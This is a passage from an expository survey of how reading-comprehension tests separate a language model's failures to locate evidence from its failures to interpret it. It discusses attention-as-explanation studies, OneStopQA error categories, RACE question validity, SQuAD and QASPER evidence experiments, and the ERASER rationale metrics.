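| DCN | 65.1% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 14.4% |
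| QANet | 83.1% | 19.6% | 28.3% | 8.2% |

Most of the agreement between models and people therefore came from the answer phrase. People had marked only about a quarter of the other words in the models' rationales.

We can learn much less from the low recall, because the procedure almost guarantees it. On SQuAD, the procedure stops once it deletes the answer phrase, because BERT can then no longer answer correctly. For the question "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?", BERT's rationale was only "Nobel Prize", while people had also marked her name and "first female recipient". BERT may well have used those words too. On average, the procedure had to delete only 7% of a passage before BERT's answer changed, which leaves little room to cover what people marked.

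A stricter check is to change the text and see whether the answer changes as it should. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) took questions such as which of two films came out earlier and replaced "earlier" with "later". They counted a model as using the right information only if it answered both versions correctly and its importance scores were higher for the words a careful reader needs. They required both because importance scores, including those from integrated gradients, do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. On comparison questions, larger models relied on the right words more often than smaller ones, but still had trouble with unfamiliar cases.

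### The dispute over attention

Attention weights have drawn more criticism than gradients. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence and applies attention once at the end.

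Jain and Wallace found that attention weights matched gradient-based measures of word importance poorly, and that changing the weights did not necessarily change the prediction. On questions about CNN news articles, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" produced practically the same prediction.

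One likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so the weight at the position of "was" also covers information about "waste". In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation on the CNN questions rose to 0.48. The same problem affects the *eLife* study, probably more severely, because its main finding concerns deep layers. By then a transformer has mixed information between positions many times, so a high weight at the position of "storm" doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the word "storm".

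Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand produces a combination the network would never have reached. They also held that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first. They pointed out that shuffling the weights tended to disturb the answers on the CNN questions, unlike on the simpler classification tasks. This part of the criticism is therefore weaker for reading comprehension.

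Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simple model that processes each word separately. On hospital notes about possible diabetes, this model scored 0.40 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when every word had equal weight and 0.75 with the weights from a trained network. They had also trained another network to make similar predictions with deliberately different weights, and with those the simple model scored only 0.50. On notes about anaemia, however, the different weights worked just as well as the originals.

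Neither side settled the matter for today's models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers. It also describes a way to train models to give little attention to words they demonstrably rely on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that attention-based methods had traced language models' answers to their sources accurately in some models and very inaccurately in others, and that some attention heads are more useful than others.

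Zou and colleagues suggest that such conflicting results may come from the lack of a gold standard for how much each word contributes. Human markings provide a standard for what matters to people, but they can't show which words a particular model used, since a model may reach the right answer from words nobody marked.

In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) moved attention weights from one model to another, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. They gave a large language model a text followed by a question and recorded its attention to the text just before it answered. They then passed these weights to an embedder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Although the embedder never saw the question, the weights made it better at grouping news articles by either topic or country, depending on the question. One embedder's score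 rose from 56.7 to 67.2 out of 100. Deleting the 10% of words with the highest weights removed most of the gain, while deleting a random 10% removed at most a quarter of it.

So these weights carried information about where to look. They changed with the question only from about the middle layers onwards, and they changed far less in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuning. Here the weights had a measurable effect on a task, but that task was grouping texts, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a model attends to the right words and still answers wrongly.

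### Attention on the evidence, and still a wrong answer

In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on HotpotQA, in which people have marked the sentences that support each answer. In the deeper layers, the marked sentences received much more attention per word than the rest of the text, even when the model's answer was wrong. A randomly chosen marked sentence had a higher attention score than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the model family. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for questions about images in which people had marked the relevant regions.

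*SelfElicit* then put text markers around the sentences with the highest attention scores, told the model these sentences were important, and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 58.9% to 68.5%. Putting the markers around the entire text raised it only to 60.7%, so most of the gain depended on which sentences they enclosed. The larger Llama-3.1-70B gained about 4 points.

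This result is a problem for the substitution test. If a person had highlighted the same sentences, under the test we would have attributed the gain of almost 10 points to help with finding the relevant text. But the highlighting came from the model's own attention, so the model already had the information about where to look and didn't fully use it.

Some of the gain may still come from helping the model locate the relevant text. Many HotpotQA questions require two facts from different places, and a model can give a lot of attention to one and little to the other. In one example, Llama initially missed the sentence containing the second fact it needed, a founding date. Averaging attention over many wrong answers can hide such cases.

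Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, avoided the averaging by checking attention for each error separately, although on a much simpler task than reading. Fifteen models were given a series of letters and had to report whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places earlier. The task's rule determines which letter is relevant, so no one has to mark it. The attention heads most important to the task gave more attention to a neighbouring letter than to the correct one in only 16% of missed matches when the match was two places back, 7% at three and 8% at four.

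False alarms looked quite different. When a model wrongly reported a match because the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late, a neighbouring position had received more attention than the right one in 91% to 96% of cases. Judged by attention alone, these are locating failures. But for 95% of these errors at a distance of two, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers that the repeated letter was in the wrong place, so the model had computed the position but made little use of it.

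Gong also intervened in the models directly. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised the median of a standard sensitivity score, on which 0 is chance, by only 0.05. Weakening the model's internal record of which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60. In this task, irrelevant material interfered mostly after attention had found the right place. If the same happens with passages, part of G − F comes from removing distractions rather than from helping the model find the relevant text.

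## Wrong answers that reveal the failure: OneStopQA

A wrong answer can show what went wrong if the question writer designed the options to do so, as in the ferry question. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, built a whole test on this principle. STARC (Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension) is their set of rules for writing questions, and OneStopQA is the dataset they wrote by those rules.

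### Four options with fixed roles

For each question, the writers mark a *critical span*, the stretch of text that contains the information needed for the answer. This is the human rationale, although here it comes from the people who wrote the question and not from independent readers. The four options then have fixed roles:

- A is correct and usually words the answer differently from the passage.
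- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C draws on another marked stretch of text, the *distractor span*. It may borrow words from that span, or state a fact from it that doesn't answer the question.
- D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

A reader who chooses B has apparently found the right text but misread it, which suggests a failure to interpret. A reader who chooses C has used the wrong text, which suggests a failure to find the relevant text. Choosing D gives no evidence that the reader understood anything.

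One paragraph in OneStopQA concerns a dispute over the right of indigenous people in Bolivia to chew coca leaves. According to its second sentence, Bolivia has obtained an exemption from a 1961 convention, "the framework that governs international drugs policy". According to the third, Bolivia argued that the convention conflicted with its new constitution. The question is "What was the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs?"

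| Type | Option | Relation to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| A | Regulating international policy on drugs | rewords the description of the convention |
| B | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves | confuses the exemption with the purpose of the convention |
| C | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution | takes the constitution from the third sentence |
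| D | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers | would suit a drugs treaty, but the paragraph never mentions it |

The example also shows a weakness of the scheme. The opening sentence already mentions the right to chew coca leaves, so a reader who read that sentence but skipped the one about the convention might also choose B.

OneStopQA has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. Each paragraph comes in its original form and two simplified versions, giving 1,458 question-paragraph pairs. Berzak and colleagues tested draft questions on 96 online participants per article, who guessed the answer, read the paragraph and then answered again. The writers reviewed any question that more than 60% of people guessed correctly, and any wrong option that more than 30% chose after reading. A simple method that matches words between the options and the text scores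 28.2% on the finished questions, barely above random guessing, compared with 33.9% on RACE.

### What RoBERTa chose

Berzak and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, then one of the best models on RACE, with different parts of the input missing. The figures are percentages of all answers:

| What the model received | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
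| Only the critical span | 87.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Passage without the distractor span | 87.2 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Passage without the critical span | 41.1 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| No passage | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Passage but no question | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |

With the full input, RoBERTa got 14% of the questions wrong, and 64% of those wrong answers were B. It chose B three times as often as C. If the options work as their writers intended, in most of these errors RoBERTa found the right text but misinterpreted it.

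The substitution test also indicates that RoBERTa loses more accuracy in interpreting the relevant text than in finding it. Giving the model only the critical span raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, the locating loss, and left 12.7 points of error. With the ceiling set at 97.9% to allow for a few faulty questions, the interpreting loss is still 10.6 points, eight times the locating loss.

These two results could have disagreed. If RoBERTa had often chosen B without finding the critical span, perhaps because B was the most attractive guess, supplying the span should have corrected many of those answers, but B answers became slightly more common. If the shortened text had confused RoBERTa and so hidden a large benefit from easier search, its errors on the full passage should have included many C and D answers, but they included few. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two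 separate experiments would be, because both results come from the same model, questions and marked spans.

The breakdown by type also shows a shift between errors that accuracy alone would miss. When RoBERTa was given only the critical span, its C answers fell by 2.4 points and its D answers by 0.4, but its B answers rose by 1.5, offsetting more than half of that drop. For some questions that RoBERTa had answered from the wrong text, it apparently misread the right text when given it.

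### How much the 1.3 points can bear

The gain is too small to distinguish from zero. It amounts to about 19 of the 1,458 pairs, and the pairs are only 486 questions, each asked about three versions of the text. At 86% accuracy on 486 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the simplest paragraphs but fell by 0.6 on the original ones.

The gain may not reflect easier search, either. Deleting only the distractor span, about 15 words on average, raised accuracy by 1.2 points. RoBERTa still had to find the critical span in the remaining text, but it gained almost as much as when it was given the critical span alone. Removing the distractor is enough to explain nearly the whole gain.

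Berzak and colleagues retrained RoBERTa for each condition, so each row of the table describes a differently trained model. The warning from Carton and colleagues about training on rationales therefore applies. For instance, the model given only the critical span may have learned that only A and B are serious candidates, so the true interpreting loss may be larger than the one measured. The comparison is still fairer than the one in PALRACE because the full-passage model also received additional training on OneStopQA, which raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

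### When the critical span is missing

Without the critical span, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 41.1%, only 3.9 points above its accuracy with no passage. The full passage raised accuracy by 48.8 points, and deleting about 38 words removed 92% of that gain. The writers had therefore marked nearly everything that mattered, and RoBERTa must have used the marked text for most of its correct answers.

The wrong answers in this condition are a bigger problem for the scheme. If choosing C means a reader missed the evidence, C should be common when the evidence is removed. Instead, it was the least common error, at 14.9%, compared with 20.6% for B and 23.5% for D. RoBERTa also chose C less often than it did with no passage. Berzak and colleagues leave this result for later study. RoBERTa may have rejected C because the distractor span was still in the passage and did not answer the question. Whatever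 the reason, a model that fails to find the evidence won't necessarily choose C, so counting C answers can underestimate locating failures.

The rate of C answers does respond as intended to other changes. It fell when the distractor span was missing and rose from 3.0% to 13.3% when RoBERTa had the passage but not the question. Without the question, a model has no basis for choosing one true statement about the passage over another.

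RoBERTa also chooses B when the critical span is missing, so some of its 8.9% B answers on the full passage may be guesses. The D answers give a rough upper limit on these guesses. RoBERTa chose D for 23.5% of questions without the critical span but for only 2.1% with the full passage. If overlooking the span has the same effect as deleting it, RoBERTa overlooked it in at most 2.1/23.5, or 9%, of questions. It would have chosen B in 20.6% of those cases, which is at most 1.8% of all questions. At least 7.1 of the 8.9 percentage points would then be real misreadings, which make up half of all errors.

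The assumption behind this estimate is questionable, because a model that overlooks the critical span still has it in the input and may pick up enough from it to rule out D while going wrong in some other way. In that case, more of the B answers could be guesses. But the substitution test doesn't depend on this assumption, and it puts the share of errors due to interpretation even higher.

The errors readers make also depend on how tempting the writers made each kind of option. If the B options were more convincing than the C options, any reader would make mostly B errors. One way to allow for this is to compare readers who answered the same questions under different conditions.

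### How people went wrong

Berzak and colleagues gave two-thirds of the OneStopQA articles to online participants, who could see the paragraph while they answered. They also tested 12 students in a laboratory. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, later recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading the same articles. Half saw the question before the paragraph and half only afterwards, and none could return to the paragraph once they saw the options. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, break down these 360 readers' answers by type.

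| Readers | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 80.7% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Laboratory | 95.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Eye-tracking, question afterwards | 81.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Eye-tracking, question in advance | 86.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

In every group, as with RoBERTa, B was the most common error and D the least common. Berzak and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading. The shared ranking could equally come from the question writers, who designed the options to be tempting in that order. Online participants did choose C more than twice as often as RoBERTa, though, so more of their errors look like failures to locate the evidence.

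The laboratory group made far fewer errors of every type. Only about ten of its 216 answers were wrong, which is too few to compare B and C reliably. But the high accuracy shows that careful readers seldom misunderstand these spans, so many of the online participants' B answers may come from hasty reading rather than an inability to follow the text.

When people saw the question in advance, C answers fell by 34%, from 568 to 374, and B answers fell by 26%, from 1,000 to 744. Seeing the question in advance should mainly help people locate the evidence, so on a simple reading of the scheme, C answers should have fallen sharply and B answers hardly at all. B's share of the errors rose from 55% to 59%, a small change in the expected direction.

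A likely reason is that people who know what to look for also read the relevant text more carefully. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, analysed an earlier version of the data with 269 readers. Those who had seen the question spent more time on words inside the critical span than on words outside it, while the others spent slightly less. Extra time on the right sentence can keep people from misreading it as well as from missing it, and can help them remember it when the options appear. Finding the right text therefore seems to help people interpret it, so the subtraction doesn't fully separate the two losses.

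Eye movements could test the scheme directly. If it is right, people who choose C should have spent less time on the critical span than people who choose B. Malmaud and colleagues excluded wrong answers from their analysis, so their results can't test this prediction. Shubi and colleagues trained models to predict a reader's answer to a particular question from eye movements, but adding eye movements to the text improved the predictions only slightly, if at all. They suggest that the models or the data may be inadequate, or that eye movements may contain too little information about how well someone understands a specific point.

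Letting people decline to choose is another way to find out whether B answers are guesses. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) added a fifth option to 180 OneStopQA questions, for cases where the passage did not support the question or the answers. On the original texts, 78.3% of answers were correct, 6.1% were B, 2.2% were C, 1.1% were D and 12.2% were the new option.

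Correct answers were only 2.4 points less common than in the earlier online test, while B answers were 4.2 points less common and C answers 4.6. If the two groups were similar, about 40% of B answers and two-thirds of C answers came from people who would have preferred not to choose, so C contains more forced guesses than B. These figures are approximate because the people and the selection of questions differed between the tests, and each of the 180 questions had only one reader. Agrawal and Carpuat also found that the questions people rejected tended to need complicated inferences. Someone who rejects such a question may have found the right text but been unsure what followed from it, which is closer to an interpreting failure than to a blind guess.

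### Answering without the passage

The no-passage condition revealed a problem with RACE, the source of the PALRACE questions. RoBERTa, trained and tested without passages, answered 47.1% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 37.2% on OneStopQA. Given only the options, it still scored 40.0% on RACE. Some correct options must therefore differ from the wrong ones in wording or content, in ways a model can learn to recognise.

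People also guessed better on RACE (39.3%) than on OneStopQA (31.9%), but they and RoBERTa were mostly right about different questions. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions and 12% of the OneStopQA questions, about what we'd expect if their guesses were independent. A test writer therefore can't rely on human guessers alone to find the questions a model can answer without reading the passage.

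Stronger models can guess even better. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports a model that scores 59.4% without the passage and 86.8% with it on *RACE++*, an extension of RACE. On one advanced level of the Cambridge English exams, the same comparison gives 51.4% and 56.9%, a gain of only 5.5 points. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes part of the problem to wrong options that general knowledge can rule out.

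RACE also contains many questions without a single correct answer. Berzak and colleagues showed questions, passages and options to online participants and counted a question as invalid only if all three people who judged it said it had no unique answer. By this test, 18.3% of RACE questions were invalid (22.5% of high-school questions and 8.0% of middle-school ones), compared with 3.4% in OneStopQA. Careless judges can't explain the gap, since the same procedure produced the low figure for OneStopQA. RACE's creators had estimated that only 5.5% of its questions were invalid.

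A later audit, *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023), examined 3,424 questions from RACE's high-school test set and found only 200 with no problem in the passage, question or options. This makes RACE look worse than it is, because even a stray space counted as a problem. More seriously, 283 questions had overlapping options, so the choice between two of them may be arbitrary.

Guessable questions, like blind guesses, make both the locating loss and the interpreting loss look smaller. A model often gets an invalid question wrong whatever evidence it receives, so the question adds to the interpreting loss even though nobody could have interpreted the text correctly.

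Berzak and colleagues estimate a realistic ceiling on accuracy by giving partial credit for invalid questions, such as half credit for a question with two acceptable answers. The ceiling is 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA, and the laboratory readers came close to both, with 84.7% and 95.3%. RoBERTa-large scored 82.9% on RACE and 86.0% on OneStopQA. Although these accuracies are similar, the model had only 5.9 points left to gain on RACE but 11.9 on OneStopQA. Someone who used 100% as the ceiling on RACE would attribute to the model 11 points of error that come from invalid questions.

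The graduate students who selected the PALRACE questions checked for both faults, so the rates for RACE as a whole probably overstate the problem in PALRACE. A larger problem is that RACE's options have no fixed roles, so we can infer little about why a model chose a wrong answer until someone has marked the text behind each option, as Zyrianova and colleagues did where they could. Of the 1,181 questions whose difficulty they assessed, 518 had at least one wrong option based on information from outside the text. In 310 others, two or more wrong options drew on the same paragraph as the correct one.

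### Short paragraphs and newer models

OneStopQA makes locating easy. Its paragraphs average 112 to 139 words, depending on the version, and the critical span takes up about 30% of them. RoBERTa could process the entire paragraph at once, and it answered 68.8% of the questions correctly without being given them. Without a question, it could not search for specific evidence. It probably picked the option that the paragraph best supported, which works because A is always stated in the text or follows from it, while B and D are not. The small locating loss is therefore a result about short paragraphs. An original article has roughly 750 words, so the same critical span would be about 5% of it. Testing a model on the same questions with the full article would show how much of the interpreting advantage remains.

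Researchers do not appear to have published a breakdown of current language models' OneStopQA answers by type, and results on other tests give only partial guidance. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares models' wrong answers with students'. The models' top wrong answer matched the students' on 53.9% of 501 questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance. Current models' errors therefore resemble human errors to some extent, but not closely enough for human error patterns to be used in their place.

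*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude on English exam questions. It showed them a wrong option with an argument for it and asked whether to accept the option. Models that answered the questions well were much worse at rejecting options built on partial truths, which resemble B answers. But a model that accepts a bad argument may have been persuaded by it, and might have read the passage correctly without it.

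A new test on OneStopQA would have to account for its texts having been public for years. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) used the articles with recent models for a different task, and allowed for the possibility that the models' training data included them. Also, a model as accurate as the laboratory readers would get only about 23 of the 486 questions wrong, too few to compare B and C answers with much confidence.

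## Is the marked evidence enough for a model? Tests on SQuAD, QASPER and ERASER

In experiments on texts longer than OneStopQA's paragraphs, marked evidence raised models' scores by more. Models got some questions wrong only when given the evidence alone, and could answer others just by noticing whether there was any evidence. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest, but these flaws in the test can still mislead anyone who repeats it with a current model.

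### One sentence instead of the whole text

A single sentence is enough to answer most SQuAD questions, whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) read 50 random questions and found that 49 could be answered from the accompanying paragraph, 45 of them from just one sentence.

They then trained and tested DCN+, one of the best question-answering networks of the time, on whole paragraphs and, separately, on just the sentence that contains the reference answer. That sentence is not quite a human rationale, because they chose it for containing the answer phrase, whether or not it supports the answer.

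A correct answer can differ in wording from the reference answer, so researchers often use F1, a score that gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is when Anna reached the harbour, the reference answer is "half past eight on Monday" and the model answers "half past eight". Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.75. The answer scores zero on exact match, which is stricter. Researchers average either score over all questions and usually report it out of 100.

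Min and colleagues also tested S-Reader, a simpler network, and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles:

| Network and dataset | Average text | F1, whole text | F1, answer sentence | Exact match, whole text | Exact match, answer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+, SQuAD | 155 words | 83.1 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| S-Reader, SQuAD | 155 words | 79.9 | 84.3 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| S-Reader, NewsQA | 803 words | 63.8 | 75.5 | 50.7 | 59.2 |

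S-Reader gained 4.4 points of F1 on SQuAD and 11.7 on NewsQA, where it had to find the answer among about 20 sentences instead of 5.

A single misleading sentence can matter more than length. SQuAD-Adversarial adds such a sentence to each SQuAD paragraph. In one example, the paragraph identifies Ed Lee as the mayor of San Francisco, and the added sentence identifies Jeff Dean as the mayor of "Diego Diego" during "Champ Bowl 40". When asked who was mayor of San Francisco during Super Bowl 50, DCN+ took its answer from the added sentence. On the harder of two versions of this test, the two networks scored 52.6 and 57.7 F1 with the whole paragraph, and 84.2 and 82.5 with the answer sentence alone. These gaps of 25 to 32 points compare with 2 to 4 on ordinary SQuAD.

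The substitution test counts all of that as locating loss, because removing the rest of the paragraph corrects the error. But a network that answers "Jeff Dean" may have processed both sentences but failed to detect that one is about a different city and game, which would be a failure to interpret.

### Questions that the sentence breaks

Min and colleagues also compared the answers question by question. The network that had only the answer sentence exactly matched the reference on 93% of the SQuAD questions that the full-text network got right, and on 86% of the NewsQA ones. The remaining 7% and 14% are broken questions. Together with the exact-match scores, these shares give the number of changed answers, if the NewsQA comparison used S-Reader, the only network with published NewsQA scores:

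| Per 100 questions | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the answer sentence | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Broken by the answer sentence | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Net gain | 1.5 | 8.5 |

On SQuAD, a net gain of 1.5 points therefore conceals about 12 changed answers per 100 questions.

Missing context probably explains some of these errors. In the sample of 50, about 8% of the answerable questions needed more than one sentence. That is close to the 7% that were no longer answered correctly, but nobody checked whether these were the same kind of question. Other answers may have changed by chance, because the two conditions used separately trained networks, and even networks trained on identical texts sometimes disagree. Training a second full-text network would have shown how often this happens.

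A model can also answer correctly from the answer sentence alone when that sentence lacks the evidence needed to support the answer. One SQuAD question asks which theory states that slow geological processes have occurred throughout the Earth's history and still occur today. The answer, "uniformitarianism", appears in a sentence about a book that promoted this doctrine, but the theory is explained only in the next sentence. A model given only the first sentence can still answer correctly, because that sentence names no other theory. The score G then counts the answer as a successful interpretation of evidence that the model was not given.

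To find out what remained once the search was over, Min and colleagues read 50 answers that failed to match the reference exactly even though DCN+ had the right sentence:

| What had happened | Answers |
|---|---|
| The answer was right but worded differently | 29 |
| The sentence or question was complicated and the network misread it | 17 |
| The network chose the wrong beginning or end for the phrase | 3 |
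| Not even the full paragraph answered the question | 1 |

One of the complicated sentences reports that Denver's defence sacked the quarterback Cam Newton seven times and forced him into three turnovers. The question asks for the number of turnovers, so the reader has to match each number to its event.

When given the answer sentence, DCN+ fell 24 points short of 100 on exact match, and all 24 would count as an interpreting loss under the substitution test. If the 50 answers are typical, only 40% of that loss, or about 10 points, came from real mistakes on answerable questions. The sample is small, so anything from 6 to 13 points is compatible with it.

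### Whole research papers

QASPER extends the test to much longer texts. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, collected 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. The question writers had read only the title and abstract, so they didn't know the answers and couldn't borrow the wording of the relevant paragraph. Other people who worked or studied in the field then read the paper, answered the question and marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer. More than half of the answers with text-only evidence drew on several paragraphs.

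The main model was LED, a transformer that could take in up to 16,000 words and word pieces at once, enough for nearly every paper. The experiments left out questions that needed a figure or table. These are the F1 scores for two kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | LED, whole paper | LED, marked paragraphs | UnifiedQA-large, marked paragraphs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases copied from the paper | 31.0 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
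| Answers in the annotator's own words | 15.8 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 39.7 |

Dasigi and colleagues conclude that better selection of evidence could close most of the gap between the model and people. This holds for copied phrases, where giving LED the marked paragraphs removed 83% of its shortfall. For answers in free wording, it removed only 38%, and UnifiedQA-large, a bigger network with more relevant training, did little better than LED. So on the same set of papers, finding the evidence was the larger problem for copied answers, while interpreting it was the larger problem for freely worded ones.

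Both percentages depend on the human scores, which Dasigi and colleagues describe as a lower bound. They scored each person's answer against fewer reference answers than a model's, and UnifiedQA-large beat people on copied phrases. If the human scores were higher, more of the shortfall would count as interpreting loss. F1 can also give a low score to a correct, freely worded answer because its words differ from the reference, as the human score of 39.7 suggests. Part of what looks like poor interpretation on these answers is therefore a difference in wording.

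The reported overall scores, 32.8 with the whole paper and 45.0 with the marked paragraphs, are not comparable because the first covers every kind of question and the second covers only the two kinds in the table. Weighting those two kinds equally in both conditions gives about 26 with the whole paper, so the marked paragraphs raised the score by about 19 points rather than 12.

A human rationale is also specific to the text in which it was marked. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) hid each QASPER paper among ten others. A question such as "What evaluation metrics were used?" has a clear answer in one paper but may have eleven different answers across eleven papers, which makes the marked paragraph only one of several good places to look. The experiment therefore added cues to such questions, such as the surname of the paper's author. Its conclusion, given in the title, agrees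 with the QASPER result for copied phrases.

### When the presence of evidence gives the answer away

Dasigi and colleagues left yes-or-no questions and questions that the paper doesn't answer out of the gold-evidence test. An unanswerable question has no marked paragraphs, so a model can answer "unanswerable" when it receives an empty text and rule that answer out when it receives any text. Some yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If someone asks whether a paper uses a method it never mentions, the answer is "no" and there is nothing to mark.

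LED's scores without the paper show how little reading some of these questions require. Given only the question, it scored 66.4 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 70.3 when given the whole paper. On unanswerable questions, it scored 66.7 without the paper and 26.2 with it. A model given no text is likely to answer "unanswerable", which is correct for every question of that kind.

One remedy would be to give the model a few irrelevant paragraphs from the same paper whenever a question has no marked evidence. The model would then have to read them to determine that they don't help.

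Newer work has the same problem. *PeerQA* (2025), a dataset of questions from peer reviews of scientific papers, tests whether models recognise questions that a paper doesn't answer. It tests them with the full text, with the marked paragraphs and with paragraphs picked by a search program. *ScholarStack* (2026) reports a result for this skill using PeerQA's marked evidence, but it counts only the answerable questions. A model that never declines to answer would score perfectly on those, so the result measures how often a model declines unnecessarily, not whether it notices that an answer is missing.

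Instructions to annotators can create the same kind of leak. DeYoung and colleagues explain that E-SNLI annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. The position of the marked words is therefore a strong clue to the label, which probably explains why BERT scored close to 100% after training on these rationales. The leak is more extreme in WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors. Annotators marked personal attacks, so most harmless comments have few marked words or none.

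### Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Accuracy registers only whether the chosen answer changes. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two finer measures in ERASER, based on the probability that a model assigns to an answer. Take the answer that the model prefers when it has the full text. Let p(full) be its probability then, p(marked) its probability when the model has only the rationale, and p(rest) its probability when the model has the text without the rationale:

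sufficiency = p(full) − p(marked)

comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(rest)

A sufficient rationale scores near zero on sufficiency because the model is about as confident with the marked words alone as with the full text. A comprehensive rationale scores high on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness is therefore a finer version of the evidence-removed condition.

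DeYoung and colleagues designed the measures for rationales that models select. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* applied them to human ones and changed the scale so that 1 is the best sufficiency and 0 the worst:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(marked))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

Both measures concern the answer the model prefers, which may be wrong. Suppose a model reads the whole ferry passage and gives D, the summons from Anna's sister, a probability of 0.6. With only the storm sentence, it gives D 0.1 and moves to the correct answer, B. The storm sentence then has a sufficiency of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though it led the model to the correct answer. This can happen in practice. With RoBERTa, the human rationales in MultiRC had a sufficiency of 0.85, well below 1, yet the model's accuracy rose when it had only those rationales. In E-SNLI, sufficiency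 was 0.77 and accuracy fell considerably.

The scores also vary with the model. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler classifiers and were less accurate. This may well be because a classifier that is less confident when it sees the full text has less room for its confidence to fall when it sees only the rationale.

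A model's default answer can distort the scores too. One harmless comment in WikiAttack wishes someone a good day, and nobody marked a word of it. The empty rationale still had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it has no text. To correct for this, the experimenters measured the probability p(empty) that the model assigns to the same answer with no text. As long as the full text raises the probability above that level, their corrected measure comes to

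normalised sufficiency = (p(marked) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The correction does the same job as the no-passage condition in a multiple-choice test. By this measure, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty page.

### Bad evidence or a bad reader?

Human rationales scored poorly for quite different reasons. In one example from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims and Wikipedia extracts, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The text introduces the album and then gives its release date, but the annotator did not mark the album's title, and the sufficiency was 0.005. In an E-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. A person can see the contradiction from those two words alone, but the model had not learned that sitting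 rules out lying down, and the sufficiency was 0.002.

The two scores are almost the same, although the evidence was at fault in one case and the model in the other. This is a serious problem for the substitution test, because the model's answers alone don't show which was at fault.

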